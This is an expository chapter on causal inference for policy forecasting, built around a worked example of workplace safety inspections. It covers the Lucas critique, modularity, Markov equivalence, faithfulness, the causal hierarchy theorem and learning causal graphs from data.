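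Lucas's example of an investment tax credit shows how large the error can be. Earlier estimates treated a change in the credit as permanent, but a firm that expects the credit to disappear next year has an extra reason to buy machines now. Lucas considered a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one. With a 14% cost of capital and 15% depreciation, switching it on raises the capital firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the earlier method implied. He assumed firms adjust within a year, and thought the ratio would be somewhat smaller with realistic delays.

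A relationship can also look stable in the records and disappear when a government tries to use it. In Lucas's model of inflation, suppliers see the price in their own market but not the general price level. When all prices rise unexpectedly, they mistake part of the rise for stronger demand for their own goods and produce more. In the records, higher output therefore appears alongside higher inflation. If the government raises inflation permanently, suppliers come to expect it, and the gain in output disappears.

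A model that forecasts accurately can still be wrong about the effects of a new policy. Lucas pointed out that forecasters often re-estimated their equations and adjusted them to match recent errors, which helped them predict the next few quarters but not judge a new policy. Having to re-estimate a model constantly is a warning sign, though he noted that new technology can also cause this. The inspectorate could check whether the share of unvisited sites that had measures changed when it last revised its inspection rule.

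A conditional probability table can fail under a new policy even if it has never changed before. The philosophers Cartwright and Efstathiou, in *Hunting Causes and Using Them*, take an example from John Stuart Mill, whose opponents thought it a law that women were poor leaders. The association might have held for centuries, whatever else varied, because society brought up and educated women differently from men. We still couldn't use it to predict what would happen if their upbringing and education changed.

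Lucas's remedy was to let the coefficients depend on the policy rule. In a graph, we add a variable for the announced rule, with arrows into I and S, so the table for S becomes P(S | I, rule). The ministry could fill in the new rows from past rule changes, or from regions that already use the rule. Lucas thought this could work only for rules that people know and understand, because otherwise an analyst cannot tell what people expect. His followers built models on tastes, technology and resources, which they believed were safe from his critique. The blog post *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (Uneasy Money, 2015) disputes this.

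### When the policy changes several variables

Suppose the ministry pays for universal inspection by charging every site a fee, and firms take it out of their training budgets. If accidents become 10% more common at sites with the same risk and measures, the forecast rises from 14.3% to 15.7%. An increase of just over 11% would cancel the whole benefit, even if inspectors worked as carefully as before.

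Medical trials have the same difficulty with placebo effects. Cartwright (2001) notes in *Modularity* that giving patients a medicine also makes them feel cared for and hopeful, which may help them recover. Researchers give the control group a dummy treatment that should have the same effect, and seldom look for a way to give the medicine without that effect.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions for an intervention, which the philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock proposed. They make a useful checklist for a real policy:

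| Condition | How universal inspection could break it |
| --- | --- |
| The policy alone determines which sites receive a visit | Inspectors who are short of time skip remote sites |
| The policy affects accidents only through visits | The fee reduces training |
| Nothing that causes the policy also affects accidents in another way | A fatal fire prompts the ministry to act and frightens managers |
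| The policy leaves the other causes of accidents unchanged | The extra inspectors come from the team that recalls faulty machines |

When the first condition fails, we replace the table for I, as we did for a lottery, but the new table may still need to include the old influences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of regular payments to people on parole, whose income still depends on their savings, their job training and help from relatives. Such an influence, called a soft intervention, adds an arrow into the variable without removing the existing ones.

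For the fee, we add a policy variable with arrows into both I and A, and replace both tables:

P(R, S, A | policy) = P(R) × P(S | I = 1) × P\*(A | R, S)

The fire goes into the graph as a common cause of the policy and the accidents. If the ministry tries the policy in some regions first, it can look for side effects by comparing accident rates inside and outside those regions at sites with the same risk and measures. The rates should match if the policy has no side effects and the regions were alike beforehand.

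Cartwright points out that the side effect doesn't have to be zero, because we can allow for it if we know its size. The ministry therefore needs a figure for the fee's effect on training and accidents, which the inspection records don't contain.

### When one site's visit affects another site

The network describes one site at a time. It assumes that whether a site adopts measures depends on whether inspectors visited that site, not on what they did elsewhere. Statisticians call it interference when the treatment of one unit affects another. The hurried inspectors are an example, because each extra visit shortens the others. A firm might also install guards at all its sites after a visit to one, or move its dangerous work to a contractor that nobody inspects.

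An ordinary lottery can miss interference entirely. If inspectors visited a random 40% of sites, they would have no reason to hurry, and the visited sites would have 4.4 percentage points fewer accidents than the others, just as the network predicts. But if hurried visits reduce adoption to 50% when inspectors go everywhere, inspecting all sites instead of none lowers the accident rate by only 2.2 points, from 18.7% to 16.5%. The lottery would correctly estimate the effect of visits at the present workload but overstate the effect of the full policy by a factor of two.

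We represent the workload by adding the total number of visits, N, as a parent of S. Suppose the share of visited sites that adopt measures falls in a straight line, from 70% at 4,400 visits to 50% at 10,000. The ministry is considering visiting all high-risk sites and a fifth of the low-risk ones, 5,200 in total. Using the original tables, we predicted 1,526 accidents. With the workload included, adoption is 67% and there are about 1,551 accidents, one more than if inspectors visited only the high-risk sites. The 1,200 extra visits prevent about 22 accidents at low-risk sites, but about 23 more happen at high-risk sites because visits there are shorter.

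To detect this effect, the ministry has to vary the workload. It could choose some regions by lottery and have inspectors visit every site there and 40% of sites elsewhere, with the same number of staff per site in both groups. It would then compare adoption among the visited sites in the two groups. The estimate would be less precise, because twenty regions provide only twenty independent observations of the workload, however many sites they contain. For a firm with several sites, the analyst could add a variable for whether inspectors visited one of the firm's other sites, or treat the whole firm as the unit.

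### When one variable covers different actions

The network predicts an accident rate of 11.0% if the ministry makes safety measures compulsory. But S = 1 could mean machine guards or a training course. Suppose that half of the sites with measures have guards and half have training, at both levels of risk:

| Measure | Accident rate, high-risk | Accident rate, low-risk | Overall rate if every site has it |
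| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guards | 12% | 3% | 6.6% |
| Training | 28% | 7% | 15.4% |
| Recorded mixture | 20% | 5% | 11.0% |

If the law requires "safety measures" without specifying which, and every firm picks the cheaper option, the accident rate will be 15.4%, hardly better than now. The forecast of 11.0% is right only if firms forced to adopt measures choose guards and training in the same proportions as the firms that adopted them before.

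An intervention is ill-defined when, as here, we can carry it out in several ways with different effects. In *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation*, Weinberger, Williams and Woodward argue that causal reasoning about broad variables works because, in many systems, the finer details hardly affect the outcome, so interventions on those variables are "unambiguous". Whether measures are such a variable depends on facts about guards and training courses that the graph does not contain.

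If the accident rate for sites with the same risk and "measures" varies between industries or years by more than chance would explain, "measures" may cover actions with different effects. Unrecorded causes can produce the same pattern, so the inspectorate should check which measures the sites adopted. If it has recorded them, the analyst can give S three values (none, training and guards) and make the policy equally specific. If it hasn't, reporting the range from 6.6% to 15.4% is more honest than reporting the single figure, though even the range requires an outside estimate of how well each measure works.

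### Cartwright's objection

Cartwright thinks that modularity generally fails, and that nothing in the idea of causation requires it. In the version she attacks, each effect must have a cause of its own that we can vary without changing any other effect. Her counterexample is a toaster in which a lever moves when the bread is done, opening the rack and breaking the electrical circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so nothing can move the rack separately while the toaster works as designed. Yet the lever still causes the rack to move. She also imagines a mechanism sealed in a vacuum, so that nobody can reach one part without affecting all of them. If causation required modularity, we would have to say either that nobody could build such a device or that its parts do not cause one another to move.

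The philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward defend a close link between causation and manipulation. *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (Hausman and Woodward, 1999) argues that anyone who holds that causes can be used to manipulate their effects is already committed to the causal Markov condition. Under this condition, a variable is independent of everything except its effects once we know its direct causes, which lets us multiply the tables of a network together. After criticism from Cartwright, Hausman and Woodward acknowledged gaps in the argument and rebuilt it in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (Hausman and Woodward, 2004). *From metaphysics to method* (Cartwright, 2006) replies that the proof is invalid, and that its premise is only that a relation is causal if it passes a certain kind of test, which is not a claim about manipulation.

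Cartwright's paper on modularity discusses a more concrete defence from Hausman. He argues that a complete cause includes helping conditions and the absence of disturbances. Two effects may share their main cause but will rarely share all of these, so something should be able to affect one without the other. Cartwright answers that a disturbance often breaks the mechanism instead of adjusting the effect. On helping conditions, she counts the toaster's bolt as part of the design that makes the toaster's causal laws hold, not as another cause within it.

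In the blog post *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*, Pearl (2007) responded to Cartwright's objection that a real policy "will not be by a precise incision". Her example was a carburettor, where the shape of one chamber fixes several causal relationships at once. Pearl replied that deleting an equation is an operation on the model and does not assume that anyone can do the same in the world. No law can stop people smoking, but we can still define the effect of smoking on cancer, and sometimes work it out from experiments that are possible. He also argued that mechanisms with a shared parameter can still be changed separately. Two falling objects obey the same gravity, yet we can catch one and let the other fall. For policies that change several mechanisms, he would combine several single-variable interventions.

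Pearl is right that an effect can be well defined even when nobody can produce it cleanly. But the ministry needs a forecast for an order it can issue, and it must know which mechanisms that order changes to combine the right interventions. Cartwright's objection applies to that step. Hausman and Woodward's argument does not establish which mechanisms change, because even a valid proof about causation in general would not show that a particular order leaves managers' habits alone. Weinberger and colleagues, including Woodward, accept that many human manipulations do not qualify as interventions and that it can take work to show that one does, but they add that this does not mean most fail to qualify.

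The objection is weakest when different people or machines produce what each table describes. Inspectors can change which sites they choose without altering how a press injures a hand, so the accident table should still hold under a new rule for visits. When several tables depend on one shared resource or expectation, the objection is at its strongest. If a hospital has to cut waiting times with a fixed staff, nurses may leave the wards, and infection rates may change as well, so a model of that hospital should include staffing as a variable. The inspectors' time is also a shared resource, which makes the table for S more doubtful than the table for A.

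A policy model also doesn't have to assume universal modularity, which Cartwright disputes. As in Dawid's version of the theory, the ministry only has to justify assuming that the other tables stay the same when the policy changes visits.

### Coverage

Most of these repairs add rows to a table, and the records may contain no data for those rows. Inspectors have never made 10,000 visits in a year, so no data exist to estimate P(S | I = 1, N = 10,000). Coverage, also called positivity or support, is the extent to which the data contain cases like those the policy would create. Where coverage is poor, the forecast comes from the form of the model or from the prior, the probabilities the analyst assumed before seeing any data.

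The form of a model can fill a gap in the data. Suppose inspectors had never visited a low-risk site. The network would still predict an accident rate of 14.3% for a policy of visiting every site. Its table for S has no separate rows for high and low risk, so it applies the 70% adoption rate of visited foundries to offices that nobody has ever inspected. That step depends entirely on the assumption that there is no arrow R → S. Without that assumption, the rate could be anywhere from 16.4%, if none of the visited low-risk sites adopt measures, to 13.4%, if all of them do.

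The prior has a similar effect in software that starts each row of a table with a few imaginary cases. With one imaginary case of each outcome, a row with no records gets a probability of 50%, and a row with two real sites that both adopted measures gets 75%. The program displays these figures in the same way as one based on 4,400 sites.

As a simple check, the analyst can list each row that a policy would use, the number of records behind it, and the share of future cases that would rely on it. For the original network and a policy of visiting every site, the adoption rate comes from 4,400 visited sites, and the row of the accident table with the fewest records (high-risk sites without measures) has 1,520. The analyst can also change the prior and recalculate, and if the forecast changes noticeably, the data are not determining it.

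Another measure compares the policy with past practice. We give each site a weight w, the chance under the new policy of the treatment it received, divided by the chance under the old one. These are the weights of 1.25 and 5 that corrected the official's comparison. The effective sample size is then

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

This is roughly how many sites observed under the new policy would give an equally precise estimate. For the 10,000 sites in the records:

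| Policy | Largest weight | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present practice | 1 | 10,000 |
| Inspect all high-risk sites and no others | 1.25 | 8,000 |
| Lottery over 40% of sites | 3 | 6,452 |
| Inspect no site | 5 | 3,636 |
| Inspect every site | 5 | 2,857 |

The policy of inspecting every site has the poorest coverage because the 1,200 low-risk sites that inspectors visited must represent all 6,000. If inspectors had visited only six low-risk sites, each would have a weight of 1,000 and the effective sample size would be 17.

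The measure can be misleadingly high. If inspectors had visited no low-risk sites, the formula would use only the high-risk ones and still return 3,200. The sum of the weights would show the problem, because it would be only 4,000 when it should be close to 10,000.

Neither check detects a failure of modularity. The 3,200 visited high-risk sites give good coverage of visits to such sites, but all of those visits took place at the old workload. If workload is counted as a variable, there is no coverage of the new workload. The straight line from 70% to 50% was an assumption, and adoption might instead hold steady up to 8,000 visits and then collapse. Cartwright raises the same worry about causal equations in general, because an equation inferred from a narrow range of values may not hold outside that range.

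The ministry could therefore expand in steps, with perhaps 6,000 visits next year. Sites adopt measures months before the year's accidents are counted, so the ministry would see an early fall in adoption in time to stop expanding. With 400 visits at the new pace, the typical error in the adoption rate is about 2.3 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 70% from 50% but not 57% from 55%.

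## Testing the graph, and graphs that data cannot tell apart

Every forecast so far has also relied on the inspection graph being correct. The inspectorate can test part of the graph with its existing records, because the missing arrows R → S and I → A imply that measures (S) are independent of risk (R) given inspection (I), and that accidents (A) are independent of inspection given risk and measures.

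### Running the tests

To test whether R and S are independent given I, an analyst separates visited from unvisited sites and compares the adoption rates of high-risk and low-risk sites within each group. In the invented records, high-risk and low-risk sites have exactly the same rate within each group, 70% among visited sites and 30% among unvisited ones. Real records would show some difference by chance even if the graph were right, so the analyst needs a rule for deciding when a difference is too large.

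For yes-or-no variables the usual rule is a chi-squared test. It divides the squared difference between two rates by the variance that chance alone would give that difference. If there is no real difference, the result stays below 3.84 in 95% of cases. Suppose that 73% of the 3,200 visited high-risk sites had adopted measures, but only 62% of the 1,200 visited low-risk ones. The statistic would be

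0.11² / (0.7 × 0.3 × (1/3,200 + 1/1,200)) ≈ 50

and the analyst would reject the independence. The test for I and A works the same way but needs four comparisons, one for each combination of risk and measures.

*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) sorts the available tests into six families, each suited to different kinds of data. Continuous variables are harder to test than yes-or-no ones. According to *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), no general-purpose test is valid for every distribution, so the analyst must decide what sort of dependence to look for. For example, a test based on correlation can miss a U-shaped relationship.

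Large graphs imply many independences, but most of them follow from a few others. *Separators and Adjustment Sets in Causal Graphs* (2018) describes a set that is enough to test, with one independence for each pair of variables that no arrow joins. The inspection graph has two such pairs, so two tests cover it. Independences that involve unrecorded variables cannot be tested, which makes the set harder to choose. *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (2024) gives an algorithm for graphs with such variables, and one of its example graphs implies 753 independences, of which only five need testing. The free program DAGitty, described in *Drawing and Analyzing Causal DAGs with DAGitty* (2015), lists a graph's testable implications.

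### What failures and passes show

A failed test shows where the graph and the records disagree. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* counts this as an advantage over measures of overall fit, because the analyst knows which part of the graph to reconsider. But the same failure can have several causes. If foundries adopt measures more often than offices do after a visit, the graph may need the arrow R → S, or risk and measures may share an unrecorded cause. The visits could also be badly recorded. If clerks forget to log some, for example, splitting the sites by the log does not hold the real visits fixed, and even a correct graph can fail the test.

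A failure of the other test is just as ambiguous. If visited sites have more accidents than unvisited sites with the same risk and measures, visits may be disrupting work, which would add the arrow I → A to the graph. Alternatively, conscientious managers may both adopt measures and prevent accidents in other ways. Sites that adopted measures without a visit would then tend to have the most conscientious managers, and sites that refused even after a visit would tend to have the least conscientious. Visited sites would therefore have more accidents, both among sites with measures and among sites without, even if the visits did no harm.

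*Separators and Adjustment Sets in Causal Graphs* warns that a failed test may invalidate anything the analyst has derived from the graph. Some forecasts are affected more than others. If R → S explains the rates of 73% and 62%, we can add the arrow and recalculate. The forecast for inspecting every site is still 14.3%, because the higher adoption at foundries happens to offset the lower adoption at offices. A ministry without records of risk would have a bigger problem, because its front-door calculation is valid only if that arrow is absent.

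A graph may pass a test only because the sample was too small to detect a difference. With 500 sites instead of 10,000, the same rates of 73% and 62% give a statistic of 2.5, well below the threshold. The analyst should therefore report how large a difference the test could have detected. Averin and colleagues note that tests also lose power as the analyst conditions on more variables, because each comparison uses fewer records.

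More records would solve that problem, but a graph can be wrong even if every independence it implies holds exactly.

### Three graphs that fit the same records

Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences, and all the graphs equivalent to one another form a Markov equivalence class. Thomas Verma and Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs are equivalent if they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two ends are not joined (Ni 2026, *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*).

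The inspection graph joins R to I, I to S, S to A and R to A. Its only collider is R → A ← S, and no arrow joins R and S, so every equivalent graph must keep those two arrows. The other two links, R – I and I – S, can point in four combinations. R → I ← S would create a new collider and make risk and measures independent in the full records, but 62% of high-risk sites have measures and only 38% of low-risk sites do. The other three combinations, R → I → S, R ← I → S and R ← I ← S, can each reproduce the records on all 10,000 sites exactly with suitable tables.

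R ← I → S is the altered graph that we rejected earlier, in which the official's raw comparison gives the effect of visits. Under R ← I ← S, sites that adopt measures attract inspectors, whose visits then make the sites dangerous. Ordering a visit everywhere would leave measures at the 47.6% of sites that have them now, but 72.7% of sites would become high-risk. The accident rate would be 15.9% at sites with measures and 31.8% at the rest, so overall

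0.476 × 15.9% + 0.524 × 31.8% = 24.2%

The three graphs give these forecasts:

| Graph (each with S → A and R → A) | Accident rate, every site inspected | Accident rate, no site inspected | Effect of inspecting every site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R → I → S | 14.3% | 18.7% | −4.4 points |
| R ← I → S | 20.7% | 12.1% | +8.5 points |
| R ← I ← S | 24.2% | 10.9% | +13.4 points |

No statistical test on these four variables can favour one row over another, however many sites the inspectorate records. Yet inspections prevent 440 accidents a year according to the top row and cause more than 1,300 according to the bottom one. We prefer the top row because the inspectorate classified the sites before visiting them and recorded their measures afterwards. We therefore use the order of events to decide whether inspections prevent or cause accidents, and the records to estimate how many.

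### The causal hierarchy theorem

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, a general result about this gap between records and interventions. The theorem is about structural causal models. Such a model has an equation for each recorded variable and a probability distribution for unrecorded background factors. The inputs to each equation are other recorded variables and background factors. The model determines the answers to questions at all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy: association, intervention and counterfactual.

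The theorem depends on a definition of collapse. Relative to a given model, a higher level collapses to a lower one if every model with the same recorded variables that agrees with it about everything at the lower level also agrees about everything at the higher level. If the intervention level collapsed to the association level for the true model, records alone would settle the effect of every policy. The theorem states that the set of models in which any collapse occurs has Lebesgue measure zero. (Models that agree at all three levels count as one, and the measure applies to a numerical encoding of these classes.)

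Bareinboim and colleagues write that the hierarchy "almost never" collapses. They mean that the causal models in which it collapses have Lebesgue measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being one of them. Lebesgue measure generalises length, area and volume. For example, a line on a page has no area, so a point chosen at random on the page has probability zero of landing on it, even though the line exists.

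The result is stronger for the two lower levels, because intervention does not collapse to association in any model. Bareinboim and colleagues prove this by constructing a rival for each possible true model. If some variables in the true model depend on one another, the rival has a single background factor that sets all the recorded variables directly. For the inspectorate, it would be as if each site drew a sealed card listing its risk, inspection, measures and accident, with the sixteen kinds of card in the right proportions. The records would look the same as now, but ordering visits would change nothing else, and the accident rate would stay at 15.9% under every inspection policy.

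If no variable in the true model depends on another, the rival model contains an effect that never shows in the records. In one example, half of all patients take a treatment and half recover, independently of each other, and the treatment does nothing. In the rival model, each patient has two hidden coin tosses and takes the treatment only if the tosses match. Patients whose first toss is heads recover with or without the treatment, and patients with two tails never recover. Patients who toss tails and then heads would recover if treated, but they never take the treatment because their tosses don't match. Both models therefore produce the same records, but in the rival, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

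For the two higher levels, the proof slightly changes how the background factors determine each individual's responses, without changing any experimental result. The two accounts of how measures work at high-risk sites differ in this way, since they agree on the accident rates but not on which accidents the measures prevent. The construction needs some randomness, so it fails if, for instance, one variable always copies another exactly. Such exceptions make up the set of measure zero.

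The rival models may include unrecorded common causes and put the variables in any order. An analyst who can rule some of them out has knowledge beyond the records, and the theorem then no longer prevents causal conclusions. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the theorem is not a general impossibility result.

In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) proved a version that does not rely on a measure of size. They call a hypothesis verifiable if some sequence of tests, on more and more data, accepts it with a probability that approaches 1 when it is true and stays below a fixed bound when it is false. For example, we can verify that two variables are dependent given a third. They proved that the cases in which the counterfactual level collapses to the intervention level form a meagre set, which is too thin to contain any verifiable hypothesis. So nobody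 could verify an assumption strong enough to derive all counterfactuals from experiments, even with unlimited data from every possible experiment and knowledge of the variables' time order.

This limit matters little to a ministry choosing a policy, which usually needs answers only at the intervention level.

### Faithfulness

An analyst who infers the graph from the records must also assume, even to find the right equivalence class, that every independence in the data comes from a missing arrow. Missing arrows do imply independences, but an independence can also arise because two effects cancel. Suppose a visit disrupted work and so made accidents 31% more common at sites with the same risk and measures. This would exactly cancel the benefit that comes through measures. With or without a visit, the accident rate would be 34% at high-risk sites and 8.5% at low-risk sites. An algorithm that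 removed the link between two variables whenever it found them independent would wrongly remove I → A.

Faithfulness is the assumption that there are no such cancellations, so every independence in the data comes from the graph. *On the Logic of Causal Models* (Geiger and Pearl, 2013) showed that every graph has at least one distribution with exactly the independences the graph implies. The usual defence of faithfulness is the stronger claim that nearly all distributions are like this, because an exact cancellation needs finely tuned numbers. For any given graph, the unfaithful distributions have measure zero.

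*ASP-based Discovery of Semi-Markovian Causal Models under Weaker Assumptions* (2019) objects that the numbers may not be random, because somebody may have designed the system so that its causal pathways cancel out. If a ministry kept sending inspectors to foundries until their accident rate fell to that of offices, risk and accidents would be independent in its records, even though foundry work would be just as dangerous as before without the inspections. Evolution has a similar effect. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, describe a gene that affects another both directly and through a third that compensates for any change. They argue that cancellation is very likely in systems with such controls.

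Near-cancellations are also a problem, because a very weak dependence looks like independence in a finite sample. Researchers therefore often assume strong faithfulness, which requires every dependence that the graph allows to exceed some minimum strength λ. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues studied how often this assumption holds in linear models with normally distributed noise in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2013). They measured dependence by partial correlation, the correlation between two variables after adjusting for a set of others, and drew the strength of each arrow at random between −1 and 1.

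For each of several densities of arrows, they generated 10,000 random graphs. With ten variables and an average of only two neighbours for each, the shares that broke the assumption were:

| Minimum strength λ | Share of models that fail |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | nearly all |
| 0.01 | about 90% |
| 0.001 | about 70% |

The guarantees for finite samples hold only if λ is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of records. With 10,000 records, λ is about 0.01, so about nine models in ten would fail.

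The assumption fails so often because it depends on so many partial correlations. Ten variables make 45 pairs, and each pair has a partial correlation given each of the 256 subsets of the other eight variables, for a total of 11,520. The assumption fails if even one that the graph does not force to zero is too close to zero. Stronger arrows help in graphs where only one path joins any two variables, ignoring the arrows' directions, but they hardly help in dense graphs, where large effects along different paths can still cancel.

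These shares depend on the range that Uhler and colleagues chose for the arrows' strengths. A model may also fail because of just one weak dependence in a part of the graph that does not matter for the policy. But the shares still undermine the argument that we can ignore unfaithful distributions because they have measure zero.

The inspectorate did not need to assume faithfulness to calculate 14.3%, because it drew its graph from knowledge of foundries and inspectors. The assumption matters when an analyst uses an algorithm to infer the graph from data.

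### Time order and experiments

Dates can show which way the arrows point and remove much of the difficulty with faithfulness. In a three-variable example, Uhler and colleagues show that if the order of the variables is known, it is enough to test whether each possible arrow from an earlier variable to a later one has zero strength. Without the order, an algorithm must examine all six correlations and partial correlations, any of which may be close to zero by cancellation.

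However, the dates must show when the events happened, not when they were recorded. If inspectors filled in a site's risk after visiting it, the recorded risk might partly reflect what they found, and the dates would no longer rule out I → R. Even correct dates cannot rule out an unrecorded common cause.

If there are no reliable dates, the ministry can run an experiment. For a chain of three variables, Ni shows that randomising the middle one separates it from the two equivalent alternatives. In the inspection graph the middle variable is I, so the ministry would choose which sites to visit by lottery and then compare the visited sites with the others:

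| Graph | High-risk sites, visited and unvisited | Sites with measures, visited and unvisited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R → I → S | 40% and 40% | 70% and 30% |
| R ← I → S | 72.7% and 14.3% | 70% and 30% |
| R ← I ← S | 72.7% and 14.3% | 47.6% and 47.6% |

The differences are so large that a trial with 100 sites would almost certainly identify the right row, and the ministry would not have to wait for the year's accident figures. It could then estimate the size of the effect from its existing records. A lottery would need about 2,200 sites to have an 80% chance of detecting the 4.4-point effect on accidents directly.

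The ministry has to randomise the right variable. If it randomised measures instead of visits, it could distinguish R ← I ← S from the other two graphs, because measures affect visits only in that graph. But R → I → S and R ← I → S give identical predictions for such a trial, so repeating it would never distinguish them.

Experiments can also reveal arrows that cancellation hides. Mazaheri and colleagues replace faithfulness with a weaker assumption, that intervening on a variable changes every direct effect that it can reach by only one route. In their genetic example, intervening on the first gene must change the compensating gene but may leave the last gene unchanged. If researchers then hold the compensating gene fixed and intervene on the first gene again, the direct effect on the last gene appears. The method may require intervening on several variables at once, and they tested it only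 on simulated data because large real datasets with such interventions do not exist.

### Restrictions on the mechanisms

An analyst who doesn't know which variable came first and can't run an experiment may still find the direction of an arrow by assuming something about the form of the effect. Ni reviews several such methods. The best known, LiNGAM, assumes that effects are linear and that the noise in each variable does not follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. If X causes Y, we can predict Y from X, and the prediction errors are independent of X. If we predict X from Y instead, the errors are uncorrelated with Y but still depend on it, because Y and the errors each contain noise from both variables. This asymmetry disappears when the noise is normal, and detecting it takes a very large sample when the noise is nearly normal.

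Another method allows normal noise but assumes that it has the same variance in every variable. In a chain, each variable adds its own noise to the effect of the one before, so the variable with the smallest variance must come first. This assumption depends on the units. Changing one variable from metres to centimetres multiplies its variance by 10,000 and can reverse the conclusion, although the causes are the same.

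These methods replace an assumption about particular arrows with one about every mechanism in the graph. That may be reasonable in a field with well-understood physical laws. These methods do not help the inspectorate, whose four variables are all yes-or-no and whose tables allow any probabilities. Methods for categorical variables also restrict what the tables may contain.

### Reporting every graph, or an average

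A more cautious option is to leave the directions open and calculate the effect under every graph in the class. For inspections this gives −4.4, +8.5 and +13.4 points, which is no basis for a decision. But the same three graphs agree much better about compulsory measures:

| Graph | Accident rate, measures everywhere | Accident rate, measures nowhere | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R → I → S | 11.0% | 22.0% | −11.0 points |
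| R ← I → S | 11.0% | 22.0% | −11.0 points |
| R ← I ← S | 12.8% | 18.7% | −5.9 points |

Compulsory measures reduce accidents in all three graphs, so the ministry could justify a law requiring them without knowing which way the arrows around I point, provided one of the three is correct. If it also allowed for unrecorded common causes, it would have more graphs to check.

Some analysts prefer a single figure and average the effects, weighting each graph by its probability. If the ministry gives the three graphs weights of 80%, 15% and 5%, in the order of the table, the average effect of inspecting every site is

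0.80 × (−4.4) + 0.15 × 8.5 + 0.05 × 13.4 = −1.6 points

None of the graphs predicts this effect, and the average doesn't show how much their predictions differ. Ni explains that the uncertainty in an averaged effect consists of the uncertainty about the numbers within each graph and the variation between graphs. Here the standard deviation between graphs is 5.7 points, more than three times the average. An analyst who picks one graph and reports only the uncertainty within it omits the variation between graphs.

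The records cannot determine how to weight the three graphs. By Bayes' rule, data shift weight towards the graphs that make them more probable. But for any tables in one of the three graphs, the other two can be given tables that make every possible set of records equally probable under all three graphs, so the weights should be the same after seeing 10,000 sites as before. Software may still appear to show evidence for one graph if the analyst gave each graph's tables their own prior probabilities without making those priors compatible. Ni attributes this apparent evidence to how the analyst set up the model, not to the data.

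The choice of weights can decide whether a policy is worth its cost. With an average effect of −1.6 points, inspecting every site instead of none would prevent about 157 accidents a year, worth £4.7 million at £30,000 each, but the visits would cost £10 million. If R → I → S had all the weight, the same policy would prevent £13.2 million worth of accidents, more than the visits cost. If its weight fell below about 69%, with the rest still divided three to one, the average effect would change sign. A ministry that is seriously unsure about the direction of the arrows would do better to run the 100-site lottery, which costs little, than to argue over the weights.

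### Certifying that the remaining models agree

The ministry needs a correct forecast for each policy it is considering, and it may be able to get these without finding the one true graph. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure based on this idea, which starts with a set of candidate models that all fit the observations. Each step searches for an intervention, within a limit on cost, for which two of the remaining candidates predict different results. The researchers carry out that intervention on the real system and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result. They stop when the remaining candidates make the same predictions for every intervention within the limit.

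If the original set contained the true model, that model can never be discarded. All the remaining candidates agree with it, so any of them will correctly forecast every intervention within the limit, including untried ones. Anyone can check whether the candidates agree without knowing which is true. Khanzadeh and colleagues also proved that observations alone cannot provide this guarantee when an intervention would create combinations that never occur naturally.

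The basic method follows a single case whose background factors stay fixed, so repeating an intervention would give the same result. Extensions handle noisy data and continuous variables. Finding the cheapest useful intervention can take a very long time in large models because the general problem is NP-complete.

They tested the procedure on neural networks that classify images. Each image had three handwritten digits, and the first digit determined which of the other two the network had to classify as large or small. In the training images, large digits were close to red and small ones close to green, so a network could succeed by using either shape or colour. Ordinary networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers were wrong, going by the digits' shapes, in 26% of cases.

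The researchers then applied the procedure to 18 networks, using ten images for each. It needed an average of 13.6 edits per image in the main setting. They could check each certificate by trying every permitted edit. For 96% of the images, the candidates included a correct description of the network, and all 1,728 runs on those images produced correct certificates.

The procedure can fail without warning when the true network is not among the original candidates. Three of the networks had an extra internal route that none of the candidates included. When the researchers also allowed interventions inside these networks, 97% of the runs at the largest cost limit ended with a false certificate. Every candidate omitted this route, so they did not differ on it and the procedure never tested for it. Trying twenty randomly chosen interventions afterwards exposed 69% of the false certificates.

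The inspectorate could make the same kind of mistake. Its three graphs differ on how visits affect risk and measures, which a small lottery would settle. But all three assume that visits work equally well whatever the inspectors' workload, so an experiment designed only to tell the graphs apart would not test that assumption.

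## How graphs learned from data perform

The inspectorate could draw a graph of four variables from what it knew about foundries and inspectors. For forty variables or a thousand genes, nobody knows enough to place every arrow, so analysts often use an algorithm to infer the graph from data. Researchers call this structure learning or causal discovery.

### How the algorithms work

One family of algorithms relies on independence tests. The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link whenever some set of other variables makes the pair independent. In the inspection records, it would remove the links between R and S and between I and A. The set that separates R from S does not include A, so A must be a collider, which gives R → A ← S. The other two links stay undirected because the graphs that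 are still possible are Markov equivalent. Each step depends on earlier ones, so a single wrong test can lead to several wrong arrows.

A second family gives each graph a score and searches for the highest. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = log-likelihood − (k / 2) × ln n

The log-likelihood measures how well the graph fits the data, k is the number of probabilities in its tables, and n is the number of records. Markov equivalent graphs get the same score. With 10,000 sites, each extra probability lowers the score by 4.6 points. A graph with all six forward arrows fits the inspection records no better than the original but needs 15 probabilities instead of nine, so it scores 27.6 points lower.

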